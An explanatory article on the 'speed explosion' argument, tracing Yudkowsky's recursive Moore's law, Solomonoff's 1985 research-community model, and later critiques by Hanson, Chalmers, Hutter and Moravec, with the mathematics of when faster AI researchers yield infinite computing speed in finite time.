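# The Speed Explosion Argument: Can Ever-Faster AI Researchers Produce a Singularity?

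## What is the speed explosion argument?

The speed explosion argument concerns what would happen to computers if artificial intelligence (AI) took over designing them. For decades, human engineers have made computers faster at a fairly regular rate, while thinking no faster themselves. AI engineers would run on computers, so each faster generation of computers would speed up their work on the next, and the intervals between generations would shrink towards zero. If the assumptions hold, computing speed would pass every finite level within about four years of AI systems first matching human researchers.

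In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this runaway process a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from the better-known "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever smarter machines. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a related model in 1985. Later writers quote the short version from *Staring Into the Singularity*, a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI.

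### Moore's law and subjective time

The regular rate in the argument comes from Moore's law. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, director of research and development at the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a trend line through data from 1959 to 1964 on the number of components per chip. According to IEEE's *Moore's Law*, he projected that the number would double roughly every twelve months, reaching 65,000 by 1975, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years. The law is now usually stated this way: the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. It is an observation that the industry later adopted as a target, and Intel's *Moore's Law* states that it is not a law of nature. According to the Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law*, the 18-month doubling time that is also quoted comes from the Intel executive David House, who was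 talking about the overall performance of chips.

Yudkowsky's essay starts with a two-year doubling time for computing speed, which is different from transistor count. It then measures those two years in subjective time: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective time is time as the thinker experiences it, so a mind running at ten times human speed has ten subjective years in one calendar year.

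For human engineers, subjective time and calendar time pass at the same rate, so the historical record cannot show which of them the trend follows. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and prefers subjective time, because chips improve when engineers think, experiment and build, and the passage of calendar time alone contributes nothing. Once the engineers are software on ever faster machines, they experience more and more subjective time per calendar year, and the choice between the two measures matters a great deal.

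### How the series adds up to four years

Suppose AI researchers have just matched human researchers in ability and speed. They need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, which takes two calendar years because they still think at human speed. They then move onto the new machines and think twice as fast. The next doubling again takes two subjective years, but only one calendar year. The one after that takes six calendar months.

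| Doubling | Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Calendar time for this doubling | Calendar time since the start | Subjective time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 6 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 8 years |
| 5th | 16 | 1.5 months | 3 years 10.5 months | 10 years |
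| 10th | 512 | about 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 20 years |
| 20th | 524,288 | about 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 40 years |

The calendar times form the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which has infinitely many terms but sums to four years. After the first doubling, two years have passed and two remain. After the second, three have passed and one remains. Each further doubling takes half the remaining time, so the total approaches four years without passing it, while the number of doublings and the speed grow without bound. The total is always twice the first interval, so a first doubling time of 18 months would put the end point three years away.

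The researchers would not notice the acceleration, because each doubling still takes two years of their own time. For them, the doublings never end. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that the inhabitants of a simulated world could not detect a uniform speed-up of that world from within. If they could see the physical world, it would appear to slow down and finally halt, because their endless future would fit into a finite stretch of outside time. Hutter also remarks that, on this argument, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect.

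### The six premises

The short version leaves most of its assumptions unstated. Written out, they are:

1. Human-equivalent AI researchers exist. They do research as well as human researchers and, at the start, at the same speed.
2. They run on the hardware they design.
3. Each doubling of computing speed takes a constant amount of their subjective time.
4. Better hardware makes them think proportionately faster, so that twice the computing speed gives twice the speed of thought.
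5. Nothing else in the cycle of designing, making and installing computers holds them back.
6. The process reaches no ceiling on computing speed.

If all six hold, the conclusion follows by the arithmetic above, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 was a supposition in 1996. By May 2026, AI tools were speeding up human scientists and automating parts of research and development, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). The series requires more than that, because any essential work that people still did at human speed would limit how fast the research as a whole could go.

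Premise 2 introduces the feedback. Chip engineers already use computers in their work, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this feedback is much weaker. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. As an outsider, he guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers, or seventeen with the newer ones. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware; Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and accept the cost. If the researchers were themselves programs running on the chips, however, receiving chips from six doublings ahead would immediately raise their progress per calendar year 64-fold.

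Premise 3  was questioned almost immediately. When Yudkowsky put the argument to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, in November 1996, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that he would need "a bit more detailed argument" for a doubling every two subjective years. The predicted acceleration depends on this premise. If each doubling were twice as hard as the one before, taking two subjective years, then four, then eight, the researchers' growing speed would exactly cancel the growing difficulty. Every doubling would then take two calendar years, instead of each coming faster than the last.

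In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky listed the assumptions his story needed, which help clarify premises 4 and 5. His researchers are uploads, human minds copied into software. Extra computing power makes each of them think faster, even when it comes from adding parallel processors. Robots give them hands and sensors that keep up with their thoughts, and the customers and investors who pay for new factories run on the same chips. Without assumptions like these, fast thinkers would spend much of their lives waiting. For a team running at a thousand times human speed, a three-month wait for a batch of chips would last 250 subjective years.

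Premise 6 is almost certainly false if "no ceiling" means that speed can keep doubling forever. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics would eventually stop the doublings, and that a finite energy supply would do so even in a classical universe. He thinks the argument still keeps most of its interest, because human processing is unlikely to be near the physical limit, so a process that reached that limit would be far faster than humans.

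Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known author, soon stopped defending it as a forecast. In a later mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified continuing the doubling time forever. This leaves open how much of the conclusion holds if the premises are true only roughly or only for a while.

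### Faster, more numerous or smarter researchers

A research community can grow more capable in three ways, and the speed explosion uses only one of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares them to the ways of being a better baker: one can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. In chip research the differences would look like this:

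- **Faster:** a researcher running at ten times human speed completes a ten-year line of calculation in one calendar year.
- **More numerous:** ten copies of a researcher work on ten chip layouts at once, and each layout takes as long as it did before.
- **Smarter:** a researcher thinks of a new kind of transistor that the others would have missed however long they worked.

Making a researcher faster has different effects from adding more researchers. Someone who looks up a fact at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra people help when the work can be divided, but they must spend time and effort communicating. The reading-group guide infers that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, except possibly when the group's members know different things and try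 different approaches.

Speed is not a simple substitute for quality of thought. Yudkowsky wrote that a chimpanzee could not do in 100 years what a human does in 95, although the two species share most of their genes. He therefore considered the merely faster researcher the dull case, which left out the difficult part of the subject.

A population explosion, Chalmers's name for an effect in Solomonoff's model, is runaway growth in the number of researchers, with each no faster or smarter than before. It would raise the number of inventions per calendar year, perhaps steeply. But unlike a speed explosion, it would not reduce the time needed for a chain of reasoning in which each step has to wait for the one before.

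### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The older idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Both arguments describe a loop in which the product improves the producer, but they differ in what improves. In Good's loop, each machine is a better designer than the last, which requires that gains in intelligence bring matching gains in the ability to design intelligent machines (Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis). In the speed explosion, the thousandth generation of researchers may be exactly as clever as the first. They have the same kinds of ideas and make the same kinds of mistakes,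 but in far less calendar time. Yudkowsky argued in his 1996 message to the Extropians that outrunning any task requires no extra smartness, only a Moore's law that feeds on itself. Hanson disputed this in his other objection, replying that computer power does not equal smartness.

Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and he stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. He also shows that they would combine well. Suppose that every two subjective years a machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The intervals are then those in the table, so infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence grow without bound. After ten generations, though, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale gives "10% more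 intelligent" a meaning.

Writers use the word "singularity" for all of this, and Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any period of accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, which he adopts, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes or anything becomes infinite. In the very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

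The speed explosion argument concerns a singularity in the very strict sense, applied to speed alone. Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and computing speed can be that quantity. If AI researchers became a billion times faster but no smarter, there would be no singularity in the core sense, however strange the world became. If physical limits stopped the doublings at some enormous but finite speed, there would be no singularity in the very strict sense either, although Chalmers thinks such a process would come close enough to deserve the name.

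## Who made the argument, and what did each author claim?

The speed explosion argument has two main sources, Solomonoff in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996. Both described AI researchers improving the computers that AI researchers run on, and both derived an infinity in finite time. Solomonoff started from research budgets and the falling price of computing, while Yudkowsky started from the researchers' thinking speed. Later authors have often treated Yudkowsky's version as a summary of Solomonoff's, but the researchers multiply in Solomonoff's version and speed up in Yudkowsky's. Neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky maintained that the infinity would actually occur.

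### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) took part in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that gave artificial intelligence its name. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of how to predict from data (Grace Solomonoff, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, 2013).

Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones for the field in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. One was a machine with roughly a human's problem-solving capacity in several subjects, which he wanted to apply to computer science in particular. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. He thought builders could make ten thousand copies in not much more than ten years. Together, these would have about the capacity of the human computer science community, which he estimated had several thousand creative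 members at most. The last milestone was a capacity many times greater than that community's, and he built the model to estimate how soon it would come.

The model has two quantities that change over time, t, measured in calendar years: c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, and x is the computing power that one dollar buys. Both start at 1, when the community is human.

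Someone spends money on AI researchers at a constant rate R. The number of researchers this adds depends on how much computing the money buys, so

dc/dt = Rx.

R = 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community.

The second equation is Moore's law with one change. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to be halving every four years, and he assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the research community:

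d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of x. If c stayed at 1, x would double every four years, so A must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When the machines equal the human community, c = 2 and x doubles in two years.

To combine the equations, write the second one as dx/dt = Acx and multiply both sides by R. Since Rx equals dc/dt, the result is

R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt.

The right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/2. Integrating both sides from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2. This provides a value for Rx, and putting it into the first equation removes x altogether:

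dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The community's growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its size. Once c is large, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a definite date. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and ordinary Moore's law continues.

The time to infinity is the integral of 1/[A(c² − 1)/2 + R] from c = 1 upwards. Solomonoff gave it for three rates of spending:

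| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Time by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His figures are five to seven weeks too long. The error doesn't affect his argument, but Sandberg (2009) repeated all three numbers when he restated the model in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

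The level of spending, R, has surprisingly little effect on the date of the infinity. Cutting R from 1 to 0.1 delays it by about six and a half years, and cutting R again to 0.01 adds a little over ten. Computing gets cheaper whether or not anyone spends much on AI researchers, so a poorly funded programme can wait for lower prices. Even at the human rate of progress, computing becomes ten times cheaper every 13.3 years, so in this model no tenfold cut in spending can cause a longer delay than that. A sceptic about Solomonoff's date would therefore do better to question the second equation, which makes progress proportional to the size of the community, than to doubt that anyone would pay for the machines.

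### Solomonoff's forecast and his doubts about it

To put dates on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about a thousandth as much by 2025, or 100 million dollars. A programme that spent ten million dollars a year from then on would have R = 0.1, and the infinity would follow some 11 years later, around 2036.

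For this case the equation gives the following path:

| Size of the research community (c) | Years since the start | Computing power per dollar (x) | Doubling time of x at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 8,700 | 15 days |

Solomonoff did not expect the community to become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually show that the equations are breaking down as the infinity approaches. He thought the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He could foresee enough new technologies to cut the cost by several more orders of magnitude. Beyond those, he admitted, "we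 only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff nevertheless thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This is a much more modest claim than infinite growth, but it would still require computing per dollar to rise about 8,700-fold in under 11 years, on top of the thousandfold rise since 1985. The community would grow from 10 to 100 times its original size in roughly the last year, and by the end the price of computing would be halving every two weeks. His equations allow this because they include no delay between having an idea for a better computer and owning one. If each new technology takes even a year to develop and manufacture, the model fails well before the community grows a hundredfold.

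The hundredfold figure mattered to Solomonoff because he was writing about the effect on society. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, each of which might take a person years to understand. A scientific community a hundred times as large could produce as much in a single year. He thought people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

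After correcting the paper, he added two afterthoughts that he expected to partly cancel each other out. Human-level hardware might cost three to ten times as much as he had estimated. But the machine needed to match the whole community might be smaller than he had assumed, by at least the same factor and probably much more. He reasoned that two experts "in the same head" are better than two in the same room. Human scientists share ideas through the very narrow channel of speech, and have poor access to the parts of each other's thinking that they cannot put into words. The parts of one large machine could exchange everything in full detail, so multiplying its capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n.

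Economists who model research usually assume the opposite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) takes an equation from growth theory in which twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Solomonoff's afterthought gives a reason why this penalty might not apply inside one machine, but no reason to expect it to disappear for ten thousand separate copies.

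As written, Solomonoff's model is closer to a population explosion than to a speed explosion. Nothing in his equations represents how fast a researcher thinks, and his text discusses duplicates and a scientific community "100 times as large" as the existing one. He measures computers by price-performance, the computing that a dollar buys, which can rise without any single calculation finishing sooner. The algebra would not change if c were read as total research capacity, so that a machine ten times as fast counted the same as ten machines.

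### How the speed version arose

Eight years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw no reason why such intelligence, once it was driving progress, should not create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

Vinge's version is Good's intelligence explosion with shrinking intervals between steps. Vinge did not say how quickly the intervals would shrink, so his essay does not imply that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. Sandberg notes that when people try to turn the argument into equations, the exact form of the equations determines whether ever-shorter doubling times produce an infinity or only faster growth.

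Vinge's reason for expecting the acceleration, however, is largely about speed. Animals often adapt only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. He called a human-equivalent mind with a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity", but thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering strong superhumanity, which involves more than speed.

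The speed version proper appeared on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996. Hanson had pointed out that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each further improvement, and that too little was known to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied with the four-year argument, which he called "recursive Moore's Law" and which requires no gain in intelligence.

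Hanson raised two objections on 17 November. He asked for a better argument for the constant doubling time, which brings back his original worry. He had asked whether each improvement in minds might be harder than the last, and the same question applies to improvements in chips. Yudkowsky's reply assumed that chips would stay equally hard to improve.

In Yudkowsky's version, as Hutter quotes it, there is an intermediate step in which speed doubles "every two years of work", before the work is counted in subjective years. Each rewording fits the record of human engineers, but Yudkowsky gives no reason in the passage to think the last one would still hold for engineers who were speeding up.

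Later the same day another subscriber, William Kitchen, addressed both of Hanson's points. He rejected the one about smartness because the scenario begins with machines that are already as intelligent as people. From there, he wrote, advances in speed alone would be enough.

Kitchen agreed with Hanson about the doubling time and expanded on his one-line objection. He pointed out that human designers already used hardware description languages, circuit simulators and programs that laid out the wiring, all of which ran better on each new generation of computers. The number of designers had also grown considerably over the previous few decades. Moore's law therefore already depended on a feedback loop and a growing workforce, yet it was still only a steady doubling. Kitchen expected that intelligent machines would shorten the doubling time, which would then stay roughly constant, with the usual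 lulls and bursts. He saw no adequate reason to assume a singularity.

This objection is better than its obscurity suggests. If the workforce and its tools kept improving while the doubling time stayed the same, each doubling must have taken more effective work than the last. The two subjective years in Yudkowsky's premise would then apply to only one period, and the figure would rise after that. The objection assumes that better tools had a substantial effect, which Yudkowsky later disputed, but the growth in the number of designers counts against his argument either way.

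Eugene Leitl, writing to the list the next day, denied that computer power was doubling every two years. He thought that progress had already entered a "saturation zone" and would come in jumps, first from massively parallel machines and later from nanotechnology. His general claim was premature, since Hutter still described Moore's law as valid in 2012. But Leitl also complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. Doubling the processor's speed alone would not make a researcher running on such a machine think twice as fast. Yudkowsky had written of "computer power" without specifying whether he meant processor speed or memory bandwidth.

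Yudkowsky seems to have valued the argument partly for its simplicity. Two weeks later, in a thread about a form letter for spreading Extropian ideas, he called the doubling claim the easiest argument to understand and an "attention-catcher". When a subscriber signing as Twirlip of Greymist replied that it was also the easiest to doubt, Yudkowsky answered in capitals that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", meaning designing ideas to spread. Twirlip replied that the people most worth persuading were the most likely to examine the claim, and that their disbelief would probably count against the rest of the letter.

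Other readers thought the scenario was worth exploring even without infinite speed. Porter (1997), in *COMP/MISC*, asked how much subjective time would pass between human equivalence and a maximum speed, such as a millionfold increase. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, which would take about 40 subjective years, or one human career. Even a low speed limit would therefore leave Yudkowsky's figure of four years almost unchanged, provided that his other premises held.

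In September 1998, after Hanson had quoted the passage in a further challenge, Yudkowsky wrote that recursive Moore's law did "not describe a plausible situation" as an actual scenario. He rejected both the endless doubling and the assumption that AI researchers would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human ones. Unlike Hanson and Kitchen, he thought the scenario was too slow. He had called it a "pessimistic projection" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He expected the singularity to come between one hour and one year after the first AI with greater-than-human technological and scientific abilities.

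Yudkowsky still defended a "least-case argument" against anyone who accepts that the world will become unrecognisable in a million years but expects the change to come at a comfortable human pace. He answered that the pace stops being human once AI systems can influence the speed of progress, and that positive feedback tends to push things to extremes. This more limited claim doesn't need a constant doubling time or an infinity, but it does need the feedback to be strong, which was the point in dispute. Kitchen had described a feedback loop between computers and their designers that had run for decades without a runaway.

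Yudkowsky did not publish equations for the speed version until 2008, but the roboticist Hans Moravec had by then written some down. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let computer speed V grow exponentially with the world's knowledge W, so that W = ln V. With a constant number of unaided humans, knowledge grows steadily and the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

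d(ln V)/dt = V,

and V becomes infinite at a definite time. This closely resembles Solomonoff's second equation, d(ln x)/dt = Ac, but the speed of the computers has taken the place of the number of researchers. The budget equation has gone too, because faster machines speed up research without anyone having to buy more of them. Moravec also considered a mixed case in which people go on contributing at a steady pace while the computers gradually overtake them, and Sandberg reports that this leads to a singularity as well.

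### Chalmers, Hutter and the question of credit

Chalmers brought the argument to academic philosophers in 2010. He credited Solomonoff with setting it out and quoted Yudkowsky for a succinct version. He mentioned a rapidly growing population of AI researchers only in a footnote, as something that Solomonoff "also discusses". This reverses the emphasis of Solomonoff's 1985 paper, whose equations describe the growing population and which hardly mentions a faster thinker.

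He discussed the speed explosion in only a few paragraphs of his introduction, and the paper's main argument, that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, does not depend on it. He also doubted that hardware trends were a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought the bottleneck was software. In another footnote, he noted that Yudkowsky's web page was by then labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

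Hutter rated the argument more highly, calling it the most compelling one for the emergence of a singularity. He named its basis "Solomonoff's law", and he too credited Yudkowsky with the succinct statement. Crediting Solomonoff is easier to defend under Hutter's definition of a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources of any kind. The extra resources might speed up the inhabitants of a simulated world or add more inhabitants at the same speed. Solomonoff's model fits this broad definition but not the narrower one, in which the researchers themselves must become faster.

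Hutter did not expect a literal infinity either, since the laws of physics would probably prevent it. If engineering difficulties stopped the process early, he thought the result might look more like the changes in growth rate that Hanson has found in economic history. Hutter quotes figures showing that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggested that machine intelligence could bring a similar jump, to a doubling every month or week. That would transform the world, but the economy would still grow at a steady rate, much as in Kitchen's prediction of a shorter but constant doubling time.

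Ord has since made the attribution to Solomonoff more specific, crediting him with the four-year series that begins with a first doubling in two years. Solomonoff's 1985 paper does not contain this series, and it starts from a four-year halving of cost. Thorstad, a philosopher, more cautiously lists the paper among defences of the "singularity hypothesis", alongside works by Good, Chalmers and Bostrom.

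It is fairer to credit Solomonoff with the loop between AI researchers and Moore's law, and with the discovery that it can produce an infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky introduced subjective time and the claim that faster researchers are enough, even if their number doesn't grow. Because of this difference, doubts about how well research divides among many workers apply to Solomonoff's model but not to Yudkowsky's, which is more exposed to physical delays, such as the wait for a batch of chips.

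In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers recalled first finding the idea of a combined speed and intelligence explosion on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point fascinated him, and he was a little disappointed that later discussions had moved away from it.

The same reply gives speed a larger role than the original paper did. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had questioned whether intelligence far beyond the human level was possible. Chalmers answered that even if human algorithms were already close to the best possible, explosions of speed and population together might come very near to superintelligence. He imagined a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and he judged that it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs.

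Five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of those geniuses would have to run about 158 million times faster. Researchers in Yudkowsky's series would pass that speed at the 28th doubling, after 56 years of their own time. The comparison overstates what speed can do, since much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building factories and running experiments, and faster thinking would not have sped up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. But it gives the speed explosion a use that it lacked in 2010, as a fallback in case intelligence turns out to have a ceiling not far above the human level.

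Chalmers also answered Hutter's claim that the inhabitants of a uniformly accelerated world would notice nothing. He agreed that they might not detect a perfectly uniform speed-up, but he expected a real one to leave some processes unaccelerated, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. Hutter had also argued that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Chalmers accepted this and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence.

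## When does the mathematics give infinite speed in finite time?

The series in Yudkowsky's short version adds up to four years partly because the researchers wait until they have a machine twice as fast, then all move onto it at once. An equation in which computers improve continuously puts infinite speed at an earlier date. The equation can also be adapted to progress slower than Moore's law, which shows how much that result depends on exponential growth.

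### From the series to an equation

Let t be calendar time in years, y the researchers' subjective time in years, and s their speed relative to humans. Both t and y start at 0, and s starts at 1. A researcher at speed s lives through s subjective years per calendar year, so

dy/dt = s.

If speed doubles every D subjective years, then

s = 2^(y/D).

Differentiating the second equation gives ds/dt = (ln 2/D) × s × dy/dt. Since dy/dt is itself s,

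ds/dt = (ln 2/D)s².

Researchers who are twice as fast therefore gain speed four times as quickly. The solution is

s = 1/(1 − t ln 2/D),

which becomes infinite when t = D/ln 2. For D = 2, that is 2.9 years.

The series gives four years because its researchers work at human speed for the whole of the first two years. In the continuous version, they install every small improvement immediately and complete the first doubling in 1.44 calendar years, 28% less than in the series. Every later doubling is also 28% shorter than its counterpart in the series. If they changed machines only after every third doubling, the total would rise to 6.9 years. The date therefore depends on how often the researchers upgrade, but the total stays finite as long as they upgrade at fixed intervals of subjective time.

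In this model, the time left before speed becomes infinite is always 2.9 years divided by the current speed, so about a day remains when the researchers run at a thousand times human speed. They experience an infinite amount of time before the end, but most of it falls in the last instants. One second before the end, they have experienced only 53 years since the start, and one nanosecond before it, 113 years.

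### Yudkowsky's recursion

Yudkowsky derived the same equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, starting from an example about money. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the payments, his total earnings after t years rise only from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars. But if he keeps reinvesting them, his accumulated money raises the rate at which he earns more, so it grows exponentially. In symbols, Yudkowsky replaces y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y).

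For computers, he writes Moore's law as s = R(t) = e^t, choosing units that make the constants disappear. R is the research function, which gives the computer speed reached after a certain amount of research time. Human engineers' research time is calendar time. For researchers who run on the chips, it is subjective time, so

dy/dt = s = R(y) = e^y.

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the date of the infinity.

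Replacing F(t) with F(y) needs a justification in each case, because F is an amount in the first formula and a rate in the second. The replacement is well justified for researchers running on chips, because the speed of their computers is the rate at which their time passes. This justification doesn't apply to engineers who only use computers, since they still live through one year per calendar year.

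In the comments, Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, disputed Yudkowsky's guess that computers from 2018 would barely speed up the company's engineers. Harris thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. Engineers had to find and fix the slowest paths through a chip, and the quality of their simulations limited how closely they could trim the design. He estimated that computers from ten years ahead could make design cycles hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed that manufacturing processes, which required a lot of physical experimentation, would develop no faster. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how heavily chip design relied on simulating physics.

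Yudkowsky used this version to show that feedback which keeps operating changes the shape of a growth curve much more than a single improvement does. He did not offer it as a forecast either. He said it was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and listed what it left out: cheaper computing would let people create more researchers, some might pay extra for faster ones, and someone would certainly try to make them smarter. It was also unclear how a whole civilisation could come to run on computers.

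Hanson objected in the comments that "recursive" was ambiguous. If it meant accelerating growth, nobody had yet shown that sped-up researchers would produce it. If it meant a loop of factors that each help the next one grow, the loop might not accelerate at all. He also called the model "extremely stark" because it omitted things that even the simplest standard growth models include. In his view, growth usually stays roughly exponential even when dozens of factors grow together. He argued that anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up and ignores diminishing returns can get an infinity on paper, but a real runaway would need a loop much stronger than everything working against it.

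### How fast does progress have to be?

The equation makes it possible to state exactly how strong the loop must be. For any research function R, dy/dt = R(y), so a subjective year at speed R(y) uses up 1/R(y) of a calendar year. Adding up all the subjective years there could ever be gives the calendar time they need:

T = ∫ dy/R(y), from y = 0 to infinity.

If this integral is finite, the researchers live through infinite subjective time by date T, and their speed becomes infinite. If the integral is infinite, they never reach infinite speed. The test assumes that R is finite at every y and never falls.

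Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition. It also appears in current work on more complicated equations, such as those with random noise (*The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations*, 2019) or delayed feedback (*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, 2026).

The table applies the test to four research functions. All four start at human speed and initially improve at the same rate, with k = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347 per year. Speeds are multiples of the starting speed.

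| Research function R(y) | Computer speed after 10 years of human research | Computer speed after 10 years of AI research | Time for AI researchers to reach speed 1,000 | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: e^(ky) | 32 | already infinite | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Quadratic: (1 + ky/2)² | 7.5 | already infinite | 5.6 years | 5.8 years |
| Linear: 1 + ky | 4.5 | 32 | 20 years | never |
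| Logarithmic: 1 + ln(1 + ky) | 2.5 | 3.2 | more than 10^400 years | never |

Exponential progress therefore leads to infinite speed, but slower progress can too. In the quadratic case, each doubling would take human engineers longer than the last, and they would fall far behind Moore's law, but AI researchers would still reach infinite speed in under six years. In the linear case, AI researchers would only match the steady doubling that human engineers achieve under Moore's law.

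Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that with "sublinear returns" the recursive version would be slower than the original. The logarithmic case shows that this is wrong for researchers who start at human speed. They always have at least as much research time as humans, so they cannot fall behind, although they gain very little in this case.

Moravec had already tried weakening the exponential assumption. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he justified it on the grounds that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, a better sorting method, a better processor layout and a better type of circuit can each double the benefit of the other two. But he thought this was too optimistic in general, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers each grew only in proportion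 to knowledge, so that total computing power grew as the square of knowledge. To his surprise, this still produced a singularity.

A quantity reaches infinity in finite time if it grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to any power greater than 1, as Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. The closer the power is to 1, the later this happens. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and the quantity stays finite. Moravec also found cases between these two. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) has a solution that grows extremely fast but always stays finite, while the solution to dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)² reaches infinity in finite time.

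This sharp mathematical boundary can matter little in practice. Suppose the research function is (1 + ky/1.1)^1.1, a power only slightly above linear. After ten years of human research, computers would be 4.8 times as fast as at the start, compared with 4.5 times in the linear case, and it would be hard to tell from the data which function was correct. With the slightly higher power, AI researchers would reach infinite speed after 32 years. In the linear case they never would, but after 32 years they would already be running at about 60,000 times human speed.

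The test also helps show what Harris's correction means for the argument. If computer time, rather than human thinking, had always been the only limit on chip research, moving the researchers onto chips would change nothing. Research time would already have been passing at computer speed, and decades of steady doubling would imply a linear research function.

More plausibly, both thinking and computing contributed. A simple model sets research effort equal to the researchers' speed to the power 1 − a, times computer speed to the power a. The same steady doubling then implies that speed becomes infinite 2.9/(1 − a) years after the researchers start running on chips. That is 5.8 years if a is 0.5 and 29 years if a is 0.9. The feedback that already exists therefore delays the infinity, but prevents it only if computing was the sole bottleneck (a = 1).

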